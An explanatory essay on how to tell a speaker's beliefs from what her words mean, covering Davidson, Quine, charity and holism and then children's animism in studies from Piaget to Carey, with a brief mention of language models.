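# Identifying the beliefs of children and AI systems whose words do not mean what ours mean

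## Why a sincere sentence does not settle what someone believes

People say that adults, children, animals and, more recently, computer programs believe things. This practice is called belief attribution, and it usually relies on speech. If a woman says that the shop is shut and seems sincere, her hearers conclude that she believes the shop is shut. That conclusion is safe only if she means by her words what her hearers would mean by them. This is doubtful for some speakers, such as a small child who calls clouds alive, or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer users. Philosophers have worked on the general problem since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly using adult human speakers as examples.

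To believe something is to take it to be so, whether or not one ever says it aloud. The content of a belief is how it represents the world, which determines what would make it true or false. The belief that the shop is shut is true if the shop is shut and false if it is open. A concept is a mental representation that a thinker uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. Someone who has the concept of a dog can tell most dogs from most cats, and expects a dog to eat and bark. The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it applies to. Two concepts can differ even if they have the same extension. In a stock example, the animals with hearts are the same animals as those with kidneys, but nobody confuses the thought of a heart with the thought of a kidney.

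A word's public meaning is what it means in the language community, whatever a given speaker understands by it. The speaker's own meaning is what she understands and uses the word to mean. Jonathan Bennett's *Davidson Review* discusses a man who says "connive" when he means "conspire." In careful English, to connive at a fraud is to look away from it. If this man says that two directors connived at a fraud, a hearer who goes by the dictionary will think he believes they ignored it, when he believes they planned it. Bennett's hearer understands him correctly, and so does not attribute a false belief about the directors to him. But the speaker still has a false belief about English, because he is wrong about how other people understand the word.

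Philosophers disagree over whether the content of a speaker's beliefs is determined by the public meaning of her words, by their meaning in her private language, or idiolect, or by neither. *Three Views of Language* describes a widely held position on which only the idiolect determines that content. Others hold that public meaning can determine the content of a belief even when the believer partly misunderstands the word.

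### The ketch and the yawl

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) describes someone who sees a ketch sail by and says to a friend, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have a smaller second mast, the jigger, towards the stern. On the usual definition, the jigger stands ahead of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. Either the speaker misjudged where the jigger stands and has a false belief about the boat, or she saw the boat correctly and uses "yawl" for ketches.

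Her sentence depends on both what she believes and what she means by her words, and her friend could work out either one if he knew the other. If she uses "yawl" to mean yawl, she believes that a yawl is passing. If she believes that a boat with its jigger ahead of the rudder is passing, her "yawl" must cover such boats. The sentence alone gives him neither the belief nor the meaning, and her sincerity doesn't help because it only rules out a lie. Even a sentence that sounds true doesn't settle what the speaker believes. A speaker who has swapped "yawl" and "ketch" and also misjudges the position of the jigger will say "There goes a ketch" as a ketch goes by, and nobody will notice either mistake.

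Davidson thinks that if the speaker's eyes are good and the view is clear, the unusual meaning is the likelier explanation. But her friend can also look for more evidence. Some observations would suggest that she misjudged the boat:

- It was far off, or heading straight at them, or a sail hid the jigger.
- As it comes closer she corrects herself without prompting.
- On other days, with a clear view, she has called ketches "ketches".
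- When he asks her to draw what she saw, she puts the jigger behind the rudder.

Others would suggest that she uses the word differently:

- She had a clear view, and she calls every other ketch a yawl too.
- Her drawing has the jigger where it really was.
- She has some other name for real yawls, or calls both kinds "yawl".
- He points out that the jigger is ahead of the rudder, and she answers that this is what makes it a yawl.
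- She learned to sail among people who talk that way.

The drawing is stronger evidence than it may seem, because it bears on her belief without depending on the word "yawl". Her answer about the rudder is weaker evidence because it is another sentence she holds true, and someone who doubts what she means by "yawl" could in principle also doubt what she means by "rudder" or "ahead of". Even her own definition, "a yawl has its jigger ahead of the rudder", could either report what she means by the word or express a false belief about yawls. Her friends would not take the doubt this far, because her other words have proved reliable for years. But a visitor among people whose language he has never heard has no words he already knows to be reliable.

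### Quine's translator

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine based his argument about meaning in *Word and Object* (1960) on a translator facing an unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the case. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said herself. Once she has a working guess about which sounds mean yes and no, she can test her translation. She points to a rabbit of another colour and asks "Gavagai?", and he says yes. She asks again in front of an owl, and he says no. She is matching stimulus meaning, Quine's name for the set of sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to or dissent from a sentence.

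A colleague, who suspects that these people recognise only parts of things and no wholes, writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Every test that supports "rabbit" supports his version equally, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Pointing to the ear and then to the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one does not settle the matter. The question uses the local expression for "is the same as", which the colleague can translate as "is part of the same rabbit as", so the man's yes fits both translations. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to make some version of this test work. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that a compensating translation is always available, however odd it looks.

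Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, which is a much stronger claim than that the translator cannot find out. Noam Chomsky objected that theories in every science go beyond their data, yet nobody concludes that those sciences have no facts to discover. Quine replied that even all the physical facts together would not determine which translation is right. His reply assumes that only observable behaviour could settle what a word means, so anyone who thinks that events inside the speaker's head also count has little reason to accept it. Critics such as John Searle added that, if Quine is right, speakers do not know what they mean by their own words either.

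In practice, Quine's translator translates the man's word as "rabbit". She assumes that he, like her, believes in rabbits, and if her translations start to make him sound silly, she first suspects that she has mistranslated him. She is following the principle of charity, which Neil Wilson named in 1959. It requires interpreting others so that, other things equal, most of what they say comes out true and reasonable.

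### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson, Quine's student, gave charity a larger role. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he asked how an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language or beliefs could work out both. He argued in "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) that the interpreter's evidence cannot include detailed information about what the speaker believes, so one theory must both interpret the words and specify the beliefs.

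The interpreter does need some starting point, and Davidson's is the attitude of holding a sentence true. One can often tell that a man holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a German example. The interpreter notices that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, and at no other time. She then assumes, out of charity, that he is right about the weather. That fixes the belief for the time being and lets her solve for the meaning, which Davidson states as a truth condition:

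"Es regnet" is true in this speaker's language if and only if it is raining.

One match like this proves little. The statement that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green also pairs two true sentences, but it is wrong as an interpretation. The interpreter can discover this from the speaker's other sentences, because he uses "Schnee" when there is snow around and no grass, and says "ist weiss" of milk and paper. So she keeps collecting sentences and revising her theory of how his words combine until it fits them all. If the theory implies that he has a strange belief, she can either change her account of what a word means or accept that he is wrong.

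Davidson compared this with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Whether someone accepts a bet depends on how much she wants the prize and how likely she thinks she is to win. A single choice reveals neither, but a rich enough pattern of choices can determine both, provided the choices are consistent with one another.

In the harbour example, the pattern of the speaker's errors helps her friend tell whether she has a false belief or means something different by her words. Suppose that twelve boats pass in an afternoon, seven ketches and five yawls, all in plain view, and she calls every ketch a "yawl" and every yawl a "ketch". If her friend assumes she uses the words with their public meanings, he must credit her with twelve false beliefs about boats right in front of her. If he assumes she has the words swapped, she has no false beliefs about the boats, and he has to accept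 only one odd fact about her vocabulary. Suppose instead that she names eleven boats correctly and calls the twelfth, a ketch far out against the sun, a "yawl". On the public meanings, she now has one false belief, of a kind anybody might form. To make her right about that boat too, her friend would have to suppose that her "yawl" applies to yawls and also to distant ketches against the sun, which is absurd. He should therefore explain her calling a ketch a "yawl" by her vocabulary in the first case and by a mistake about the boat in the second.

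The same problem arises with speakers of our own language. The article *Donald Davidson* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses people "in line at the supermarket" as an example of speakers we interpret.

### Can charity hide a real mistake?

An interpreter who assumes people are right whenever she can may explain away their real errors. Suppose a railway diverts a night train without telling anyone, and a passenger who wakes as it pulls into York says, "This is Leeds." A crude principle of charity, which favors whichever interpretation makes the most sentences true, gives her a reason to think that by "Leeds" he means York, but he plainly means Leeds and is wrong. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, raised this problem for social science, where common versions of the principle seem to undermine good accounts of people being irrational.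 Part of his answer is that translators need charity to produce a provisional first translation, which they can then use to identify any irrationality.

The more usual reply is that the interpreter should minimise inexplicable error rather than all error. Richard Grandy's *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) is the standard reference for what he called the principle of humanity. According to Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy*, the interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to reality, and attributes to him the attitudes she supposes she would have in his circumstances. She can therefore conclude that someone asleep on that train expected Leeds, since anyone in his position would have.

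David Lewis (1974) made the idea more exact in *Radical Interpretation*, a title he borrowed from Davidson. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and nothing else about him. Lewis says she should ascribe to Karl even the errors she would have made with his evidence and training. More precisely, some common method of learning from experience should lead roughly to her beliefs when applied to her history, and roughly to Karl's when applied to his. Davidson's own statement of charity already allowed for "explicable error", so the two views differ less than they may seem to.

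I think the reply succeeds against the objection as stated — the trouble is how much it asks the interpreter to know.

The interpreter has to know which errors are explicable for this particular speaker. Lewis grants that training may have changed how Karl reasons, such as whether he has learned to beware of hasty generalisation. Common sense does not supply these details, so Lewis idealises them away and advises against applying the principle too strictly. The missing details matter little when the speaker is an adult neighbour. But if the speaker's senses or schooling differ greatly from the interpreter's, "what would I have believed in her place?" may have no clear answer, and somebody has to find out by experiment what mistakes such speakers make.

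Lewis also complained that Davidson's method relies too much on speech and too little on the rest of what people do. He preferred to start with all of Karl's behaviour and the evidence Karl has had, work out what Karl believes and wants, and only then ask what his words mean. The beliefs have to give Karl good reasons for his actions. This approach helps in the harbour wall case. If the speaker is waiting for her brother's boat, a ketch she has known for years, and she gets up to wave as this one comes in, she has recognised the ketch, whatever she calls it.

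Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence always leaves a single answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case of Davidson's in which a speaker often applies "blue" to things that most people call green, such as emeralds. The interpreter can say that her "blue" means green and that her beliefs are true, or that her "blue" means blue and that she wrongly believes emeralds to be blue. Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. He thought this was harmless, just as a temperature can be given in Fahrenheit or centigrade, and unlike Quine he did not infer that there are no facts about meaning. Lewis was convinced, though he offered no proof, that if two interpretations ever satisfied every constraint perfectly and still differed on what Karl believes, philosophers must have missed a constraint.

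Lewis's version of charity does seem to favour the answer that the speaker who calls emeralds "blue" is using the word unusually. If the speaker has normal sight and sorts emeralds with grass and away from the sky, an unusual use of "blue" would be much easier to explain than a false belief about the emeralds' colour. Davidson could accept all of that and still say that preferring this answer reflects the interpreter's standards of good sense, not a further fact about the speaker.

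### Holism

What a belief is depends partly on the beliefs around it, which philosophers call holism, so interpreters have to work with whole patterns. Someone who believes that a yawl is passing will normally also believe that a boat is passing, that it floats and that it has masts. A speaker who thinks that yawls have three masts is wrong about yawls. One who says that yawls nest on cliffs and eat herring has probably attached the word to a seabird, in which case she expresses no belief about boats when she says that a yawl is passing. There is no exact number of odd beliefs at which a speaker's belief stops being about boats.

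An extreme holist would say that any difference in the surrounding beliefs changes a belief's content. Then a sailor and a landlubber could never both believe that a yawl is passing. They could not disagree about it either, because disagreement requires one person to reject the same content that the other accepts. A moderate holist requires only that the surrounding beliefs overlap substantially. Davidson considers such overlap enough, and argues that people can disagree meaningfully only against a background of agreement.

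Holism also blurs the line between changing one's mind (accepting different statements) and conceptual change (coming to have different concepts). A speaker who revises one sentence about yawls has changed her mind about yawls, but if she revises most of her sentences about them, it becomes natural to say that she has a new concept under the old word. Davidson denies that any general principle or evidence can force the choice between different beliefs and different concepts. When only one word for one boat is in doubt, years of shared talk will usually settle the question in practice. An interpreter has less to settle it with when more of the speaker's other sentences also sound false.

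## Children who say that clouds are alive

Small children sometimes use words with different meanings from ours. A five-year-old uses most everyday words as her parents do, but she may also say that the moon follows her home, that the rain is naughty and that clouds are alive. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget collected many such remarks in Geneva in the 1920s, and psychologists still disagree about what the children believed.

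### What Piaget asked and what he concluded

In *The Child's Conception of the World*, Piaget (1929) wanted to know how children naturally picture the world at different ages. He thought a fixed questionnaire could put ideas into a child's head. "What makes the sun move?" suggests an outside agent, and a child who had always thought the sun moved by itself may invent one. Watching children without questioning them avoids this problem but leaves too much unclear about what they believe. Piaget imagines a boy who thinks he is alone and asks a road roller whether it has flattened all those big stones. An observer cannot tell whether the boy is playing or really thinks the machine is a person.

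Piaget therefore adapted the way psychiatrists examine patients into what he called the clinical method. The interviewer lets the child talk, forms a guess about what she thinks, and tests it by varying the questions and suggesting the opposite. According to the Centre Jean Piaget's page on the French original, *La représentation du monde chez l'enfant*, the book was the first to present the method in detail.

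He ran one inquiry into which things are conscious, asking for example whether the sun knows that it is moving, and a separate one into which things are alive. He sorted the answers about life into four stages. The ages are rough, and they overlap:

- Until six or seven, children call anything alive that is active in any way.
- Until about eight, they call things alive if they move.
- From then until eleven or twelve, they require the thing to move by itself.
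- After that, they restrict life to animals and plants, or to animals alone.

His stages for consciousness are nearly parallel. Children first treat everything as conscious, then things that can move, then things that move of their own accord, and finally only animals.

Some children explicitly connected life, movement and knowledge. An interviewer asked Mart, aged eight years and ten months, whether things know their own names. Mart answered both no and yes about matches, but when pressed for one answer chose no, "because they are not alive". Mart said that the moon does know its name, "because it's alive, it moves". Mart said that the Rhône knows its name too, and that it is alive because it flows into the Arve. Mey, aged ten, said that the sun doesn't know its name because it isn't alive, and couldn't decide about trees.

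Piaget also relied on things children said unprompted. Del, who was six and a half, saw a ball rolling towards an adult and asked, "Does it know you're there?" When someone told Del that dead leaves are certainly dead, Del objected that they move with the wind.

Piaget concluded that young children are animists, meaning that they believe many lifeless things are alive and conscious. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (Airenti, 2018) describes his explanation. Piaget thought that until four or five, a child does not separate her own mental life from the outside world, so if a wall scratches her, she thinks it meant to. Later she has explicit animist beliefs and defends them when an adult questions her. Piaget attributed this to egocentrism, a child's tendency to take her own point of view for the only one, and thought that it gives way to causal reasoning by about twelve.

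### Three ways to take the child's answer

Suppose a six-year-old says that clouds are alive, and gives as her reason that they move. A hearer could take her in any of these ways:

- She has the same concept of life as adults and a false belief about clouds. She thinks that clouds belong with dogs and daisies.
- She means something else by "alive", perhaps "active" or "moves by itself". If she means "active", she is right about clouds. If she means "moves by itself", she is wrong only about what pushes them, which is a much smaller mistake.
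- She has no settled belief about the matter. She is improvising an answer to an odd question, playing along, or speaking figuratively.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, has proposed that no adult word matches young children's concept of life. If she is right, "active" is only a rough translation of what they mean by "alive".

The principle of charity seems to favour the reading on which these children mean something different by "alive", but thinking that a cloud is alive could easily be the kind of natural mistake that Grandy and Lewis allowed for.

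Her reason, "because they move", does not settle the matter either. She may be giving evidence, as an adult might say that the hedgehog must be alive because it moved, or she may be saying what "alive" means to her. Learning that the wind pushes the clouds would give her less reason to think them alive if movement was only her evidence, but it would make no difference if "alive" just means "moving" to her. Del's remark about the leaves fits the second interpretation better, since Del already knew that the wind was moving them.

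If a child uses "alive" to mean "moves by itself", her answer should depend on what she thinks moves the clouds. According to *Organizer influence on children's responses to questions of physical causality*, Piaget found that children of about five tend to say that clouds move when we do, and children of about six tend to say that God or large men move them. A six-year-old who uses "alive" this way and thinks that God moves the clouds should say that clouds are not alive.

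The more common test is to ask about other properties that living things have. Each way of taking the child leads to different expectations:

| Question | Same concept, false belief | Different meaning | No settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cloud grow, breathe or need food? | Yes, if she thinks living things in general do | No, unless she has some other reason to think so | Depends on the wording |
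| Does it feel anything? | Perhaps | No, unless she has some other reason to think so | Yes, if the question invites a story |
| Is a rolling bicycle alive? | No, if she knows it is a machine | Yes for "active", no for "moves by itself" | No steady answer |
| Is a tree alive? | Yes, if she has learned that trees grow and feed | Doubtful | No steady answer |
| Does she say the same next week? | Yes | Yes | Often not |

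Asking whether a cloud grows or needs food is a better test of whether a child shares the adult concept of being alive than asking whether it feels, because most adults say that a tree is alive but deny that it feels. The better questions work only if the child already connects growth and food with life. If she says that a cloud is alive but does not eat, she may not have learned that living things need food or water, so an interviewer also needs to know whether she thinks that dogs and plants take them in.

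It can also be unclear what a child means by the words for the properties. One child in Piaget's interviews about names said that a pencil knows its name because the name is written on it where it is made, but that it does not know it is black or long. The same child said that clouds cannot see us, because they have no eyes, but know their names "because they know they are called clouds". Here "knows its name" may mean little more than "has a name". Reading the answer as a belief about the minds of pencils assumes that the child uses "know" as adults do, and the same assumption was doubtful for "alive". Mart's answers have this problem too. Mart does seem to infer from the moon's being alive that it knows its name, as someone with a false belief about a living, thinking moon would. But Mart also said that the Rhône knows its name because it is the Rhône, and that the wind knows its name because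 it makes it windy.

### Does a thing that is alive also breathe?

Klingensmith's *Child Animism: What the Child Means by "Alive"* (1953) was an early attempt to apply the property test. Klingensmith asked children whether various objects were alive and whether they had other capacities that go with life, such as feeling. Children who called a lifeless object alive often denied that it had those capacities. This is hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that children's answers about life and about consciousness are two signs of one animist outlook. It fits well with the idea that the children meant something different by "alive". The evidence about feeling is weaker than it looks, though, because someone can use "alive" correctly and still deny that a living thing feels.

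A Japanese team asked about a wider range of properties. In *Children's Concept of Life and the Development of Cues for It*, Miyamoto, Tanabe and colleagues (1967) interviewed 52 children aged four to eight about the sun, a plant, a stone, a bicycle, a desk, a dog and a goldfish. They asked whether each object was alive, and about its sensation, growth, breathing, motion, emotion, thinking, communication and needs such as hunger. For each age, they calculated how closely the answers about each property were associated with the answers about life.

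Many of the four-year-olds called inanimate objects alive. Far fewer children did so from age five on, although most insisted that the sun was alive up to the age of six. The correlations between "alive" and the other properties were all low at four, higher at five, and very high for most properties at seven and eight.

The low correlations at age four count against Piaget's account, and also against the simplest version of the different meaning, that four-year-olds in general mean "moves" by "alive". If they did, their answers about motion should have correlated closely with their answers about life. When the younger children gave reasons, they mostly mentioned outward appearance, such as eyes and a nose. Still, a low correlation across a group does not prove that each child answered at random. If one child calls things alive when they move and another when they have a face, each may be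 consistent, but their pooled answers will look disorderly. Testing this would require asking the same child about many objects, and then asking her again on another day.

The high correlations later on also prove less than they seem to about the sun. Take an imaginary child who says that the dog, the goldfish, the plant and the sun are alive, and that the dog, the goldfish and the plant breathe. Three objects get two yeses, the sun gets a yes for life and a no for breathing, and the stone, the bicycle and the desk get two noes. The correlation for yes-or-no answers is then

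(3 × 3 − 1 × 0) / √(4 × 3 × 3 × 4) = 9/12 = 0.75.

That correlation is high because the child agrees with adults on the easy cases. But about the sun, the only object on which she disagrees with them, she answers just as someone who meant "active" would. The example also shows why Miyamoto and colleagues calculated the highest value each correlation could reach. If a child thinks that everything that breathes is alive but that some living things do not breathe, the correlation cannot reach 1, however consistent her thinking is.

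### What preschoolers know about dolls and rocks

The children Piaget interviewed might have known more about living things than they showed, because he asked about things like the sun, clouds and rivers. Gelman, Spelke and Meck (1983) point out in *What Preschoolers Know About Animate and Inanimate Objects* that small children know little about these things, which do seem to move without an outside cause. Gelman and her colleagues asked instead about people, cats, dolls, puppets and rocks. Their questions covered actions (can it eat, run or breathe?), parts (does it have a stomach?), mental states (can it feel sad or remember?) and interactions in both directions. A child had to say both whether she could talk to a doll and whether the doll could talk to her.

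In the first experiment, eight three-year-olds and eight four-year-olds answered almost perfectly about the person and the rock. The three-year-olds gave the adult answer 89% of the time when asked whether a doll can do things like see and eat, and the four-year-olds did so 95% of the time. Questions about mental states were harder, and the two groups gave the adult answer about the doll 71% and 86% of the time. The children said that they could talk to a doll or hug it, but that it could not talk to them or hug them.

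The researchers counted a wrong answer about a doll as right if the child, when probed, added that the doll did it only for pretend. But they probed only 4% of the answers about dolls, so this charitable scoring can't account for much of the result.

A second experiment included a puppet, which moves when somebody works it. If the children had judged what a thing can do by whether it moves at all, they should have misjudged the puppet. But on questions about actions, even the three-year-olds gave the adult answer about the puppet 94% of the time, and children of all three ages explained that puppets do not move on their own. So children seem to care whether a thing moves by itself several years before Piaget's third stage.

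The researchers did not set out to ask about the word "alive", but several children used it in their explanations. One, aged three years and three months, said that a doll can throw a ball if you put a tiny ball in place and move her arm, but that she can't do it herself "cuz she's not alive". Another child, just over four, said that a doll can't play with you because it isn't alive. When the interviewer asked what being alive means, the child answered, "It means to move and do things, like take stuff downstairs".

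That is close to a definition, and is the most direct evidence here that some children mean "active" or "acts by itself" by "alive". It is open to the same doubt as the boat-watcher's own definition of "yawl", because many adults would also begin by saying that living things move and do things, and then add plants when reminded. But a child who went by this definition could reasonably say that clouds are alive, since from the ground they seem to move by themselves.

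The preschoolers' success with dolls makes Piaget's explanation hard to believe, because a three-year-old who could not separate her own mental life from the outside world should have trouble with dolls too. He could still be right about clouds, since a child who understands dolls may be confused about the sky.

### Robots

Robots are a harder case for the property test because they are not alive but move by themselves and sometimes have faces. Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023), in *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, interviewed 44 three-year-olds and 45 five-year-olds over video calls. Each child saw an unfamiliar animal such as a tapir, an unfamiliar machine such as a voice recorder, and two robots called Nao and Dash. Nao has a head, arms and legs, and Dash is a round blue device on wheels with a single eye. The experimenter asked whether each one could talk, had feelings,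 could think and was alive.

The children also did a task that needed hardly any words. They saw a picture of an object with a blank square in the middle and chose what belonged inside, either something biological, such as a heart or bones, or something mechanical, such as gears or wires. Each object came up four times.

The five-year-olds knew that robots have mechanical parts inside. On average they chose the mechanical part 3.3 times out of four for Dash and 3.2 times for Nao, and 29 of the 45 chose it every time for Dash. Yet they were split on whether either robot was alive. By contrast, 93% said that the animal was alive and 84% that the machine was not. The three-year-olds chose hearts and gears about equally often for the robots. They were also split on whether the robots were alive, but 73% said that the animal was.

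If a child thought that a robot was alive in the way a tapir is, we would expect her to put a heart in it. Goldman and colleagues expected the answers on the two tasks to correlate, but they did not. Among all 89 children, the correlation between saying that a robot was not alive and giving it mechanical insides was 0.03 for Nao and −0.09 for Dash. The five-year-olds were also divided on whether Dash was alive, though they mostly denied that it could talk, feel and think.

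This is what we would expect if some five-year-olds call a robot alive because it moves by itself. It counts against the idea that they think robots are living creatures with hearts and lungs, but it does not rule out guessing. Each child answered only once whether each robot was alive, so an even split could come from children with firm, opposite opinions or from children with no opinion. A child might also mistakenly think that some living things run on gears.

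In the eight-second videos, one robot moved towards a ball and the other moved away from it, and this made no difference to the interview answers. This may not show whether the children took "alive" to mean "acts for a purpose", because small children may not have noticed what the robot was doing with the ball. The comparison also doesn't test whether self-movement matters, since both robots moved by themselves. In an earlier study that Goldman and colleagues describe, children aged three to five each played with one of four robotic animals, some of which responded to what the child did. The older children called the responsive robots alive more often, while the younger children called the unresponsive ones alive more often. So the younger children don't seem to have used "alive" to mean "responds to what I do".

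### How much of the answer comes from the question?

A small study at the end of the paper by Gelman and colleagues poses the most difficulty for anyone who attributes a belief about clouds to a child. Eight five-year-olds all gave sensible accounts in the ordinary interview about people, dolls and rocks. The researchers then asked them Piaget-style questions, such as whether the clouds know that they're moving. Two children continued to answer sensibly, two became confused, and four began to give animistic answers.

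A girl of five and a half explained that a rock can't feel sad and that a doll can't dream. She then said that clouds know they are moving, that the rain likes to water the flowers, and that the flowers don't want to get wet because they are afraid. But when the interviewer asked, "Can flowers be afraid?", she said no.

A child named Heath did much the same with a river. At first Heath said that a river can't talk because it has no mouth, and can't remember because "it doesn't have a remember thing". When the interviewer asked whether the river wants to grow, Heath said that it doesn't, because it dislikes the rain coming down, and that it likes to eat fish. The interviewer objected that, according to Heath's earlier answers, rivers don't eat. Heath replied, "He does when you give him mouths."

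Gelman and colleagues blame the form of the question. "Does the wind know that it moves?" presupposes that wind can know things. A child who hears an adult ask this seriously may take it as an invitation to pretend, and say yes. A result from another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they left the rock out of the interview, eight three-year-olds gave the adult answer about whether a doll can respond to them only 41% of the time. The researchers suggest that questions about a rock had shown children that the interview was not a game.

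They admit that their interviews differed from Piaget's in other ways. They asked each question about every object before moving on, which may have encouraged the children to compare the objects. They also interviewed only eight children. Still, it is hard to say that the girl believed flowers are afraid, because she gave the opposite answer to a plainer question a moment later. If she had any belief about flowers, her answer to the plainer question is better evidence of it.

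Airenti objects more generally that treating things as people is a way of dealing with them and needs no belief about what they are. Adults reproach a car that won't start, though they know it has no mind. Airenti says that she too would call the rain naughty if it fell on a day she had set aside for gardening. When Piaget asked a six-year-old called Jac whether the sun moves, Jac said that it follows us when we walk. Piaget would then ask such children which of two people walking in opposite directions the sun would follow. Most of them had probably never thought about this, so his questions made them produce a belief and then defend it.

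This works well for a two-year-old who complains of "the wall who hit me", and for talk of naughty rain, but less well for Mart, who was giving reasons for an answer rather than complaining about the moon.

Piaget knew that interviewers can put words into children's mouths. He wanted the questions to follow, in matter and form, the ones children of the same age ask of their own accord, which is why Del's question about the ball mattered so much to him. He thought that an interviewer needed at least a year of daily practice, because beginners either suggest everything they hope to find or look for nothing and find nothing. He also warned against taking everything a child says in half an hour as equally serious. To separate the answers he distinguished five kinds:

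- an answer at random, from a child who is bored or has not understood
- romancing, in which she makes up a story without really believing it
- a suggested conviction, which she takes from the question or offers to please the interviewer
- a liberated conviction, which she works out for the first time in reply to the question, though the question did not suggest it
- a spontaneous conviction, which she already had

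A child who gives an answer only because the question suggested it should drop it when the interviewer suggests something else. Piaget also trusted an answer more if many children of the same age gave it. Neither check fully answers the results with the five-year-olds. If a form of question leads children to pretend, it will do so with many of them, and their stories may well be alike because the questions are alike. Heath also kept to an answer after a counter-suggestion, by adding mouths to the river.

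The category of liberated conviction is more useful than critics of the interviews tend to allow. It covers a child who has never wondered whether clouds are alive but who, when asked, reasons honestly from what she thinks about movement and comes to believe her answer. Because she did not believe it before she was asked, anyone who attributes the belief to her has to say whether they mean before or after the interview.

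Del is the best evidence that Piaget's questions did not create everything he found. Nobody had asked Del whether a ball can know things or suggested that movement counts against being dead. Asking whether the ball knows does not show that Del believed it did. The remark about the leaves is stronger evidence, because Del used their movement to argue that they were not dead. It supports Piaget's claim that children connect life with movement, but it doesn't settle whether Del had a false belief about leaves or used "dead" for things that lie still.

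In 2006, the psychologist Niklas Pramling reexamined how the children in Piaget's transcripts spoke. His title quotes a child who said that the clouds are alive because they fly in the air "as if they were birds". Pramling argues that anyone interpreting such interviews has to allow for figurative language. The words "as if" show that this child was comparing clouds with birds, not mistaking them for birds. This casts doubt on whether the child meant "alive" literally, though the child could have meant it literally and given the comparison as the reason.

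An interviewer can try asking whether the clouds are really alive. When children told Piaget that a dream was in front of them, he asked whether it was really there or only seemed to be. He found that most of these children could not tell the two apart, so the question failed with the children he most needed it for. But one of the four-year-olds in the doll interviews said that a doll sees "for pretend" and a person sees for real, and explained that dolls are not real. If a child who can make this distinction says that a cloud is alive for real, she is probably not playing, but she may still mean only that it moves.

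## Children's concepts that no adult word translates

Susan Carey's daughter Eliza was about three years and eight months old when she asked her mother, "Isn't it funny—statues aren't alive but you can still see them?" When Carey asked what was funny about that, Eliza said, "Grandpa's dead and you can't see him." Carey explained that people and animals are first alive and then dead, but that chairs are never alive and so can't die. Eliza agreed that tables and chairs are neither alive nor dead, but she found it funny that you can still see them too.

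Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, reports several such conversations. At two and a half, Eliza learned that her grandfather had died before she was born, and gathered that you can't talk to dead people. A year later she wondered how dead people go to the bathroom. When Carey asked whether Eliza's toy bear was alive, Eliza said the bear was dead, was baffled by her own answer, and settled on "in between alive and dead".

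Adults aren't puzzled that statues can be seen, because statues are inanimate rather than dead, and only the dead are gone. Carey thinks that Eliza still had a single concept, which she expressed with both "dead" and "not alive", and which combined what adults separate as dead, inanimate, absent and unreal. On this account, she was puzzled because her grandfather and the statues both fell under that concept, yet she could see only the statues.

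It is hard to imagine how Eliza, who saw tables and chairs every day, could have had the adult concept of an inanimate thing and come to believe that such things are invisible. Her expectation makes more sense if she carried it over from dead people, which suggests that she was already treating the dead and the inanimate alike. It is harder to rule out that she had separate concepts of the dead and the inanimate but only one phrase for both, and that the phrase misled her. But Carey says that whenever she found a child meaning something different by a word, she found the same difference using sorting tasks and other methods that did not involve the word.

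Other children's answers support the same conclusion, though less clearly. When interviewers asked preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, the children named George Washington, their grandfathers, monsters, fairies and pictures, but not tables or chairs. Carey takes this to show what "not alive" means to them. But an adult asked to name things that aren't married wouldn't say "a table" either. Eliza's remark comes from one mother's record of one child. Her words differ slightly in a later retelling by Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev, in *Theories of Development*, but the conflict between Grandpa and the statues remains.

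### Changing a belief and changing a concept

A child who learns that a cricket's ears are on its legs has only changed a belief, because she already had the concepts of a cricket, an ear and a leg. After conceptual change, as Carey uses the term, a child can believe things that she could not have thought before. Carey and colleagues say that preschoolers cannot yet think what adults mean by "animals and plants are alive". They describe three kinds of conceptual change:

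- **Differentiation**: one concept gives way to two or more, and the old one drops out. The experimenters of the seventeenth-century Florentine Academy had a single concept covering both heat and temperature, which Joseph Black separated in the eighteenth century. A child who learns to tell collies from poodles has not changed her concepts in this sense, because she keeps the concept of a dog.
- **Merging**, or coalescence: one new concept covers things that the thinker used to take for fundamentally different kinds. Carey thinks that preschoolers see animals as beings that act, and plants as something more like rocks. Later they class both as living things.
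- **Change of core**: the property that explains a thing's other properties becomes a different one. A four-year-old told his mother, Barbara Dosher, that dogs have baby dogs but that worms have "short worms". For him babies were small, helpless creatures that need looking after, and a small worm can do as much as a big one. Older children think of a baby first of all as offspring.

Carey argues that such changes happen together across a group of connected concepts. The child's group and the adult's are then locally incommensurable, a term she takes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It means that beliefs formed with one group cannot be stated using the other, even though children and adults share most of the surrounding language.

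Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, looked for people who had learned many facts without changing their concepts. They tested adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes severe intellectual disability but largely spares language. These adults knew as many facts about animals as ordinary twelve-year-olds, but none had the understanding of life and death that ordinary six-year-olds reach. So someone can accept many true sentences about animals and still not mean by "alive" what other adults mean.

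Carey (2000) concludes in *Science Education as Conceptual Change* that preschoolers who insist that cars are alive have a true belief formed with different concepts from ours, rather than misapplying the adult concept of life to cars. One child said that buttons are alive because they hold your pants up. If the child used "alive" to mean something like active, useful and real, then the child was right about buttons.

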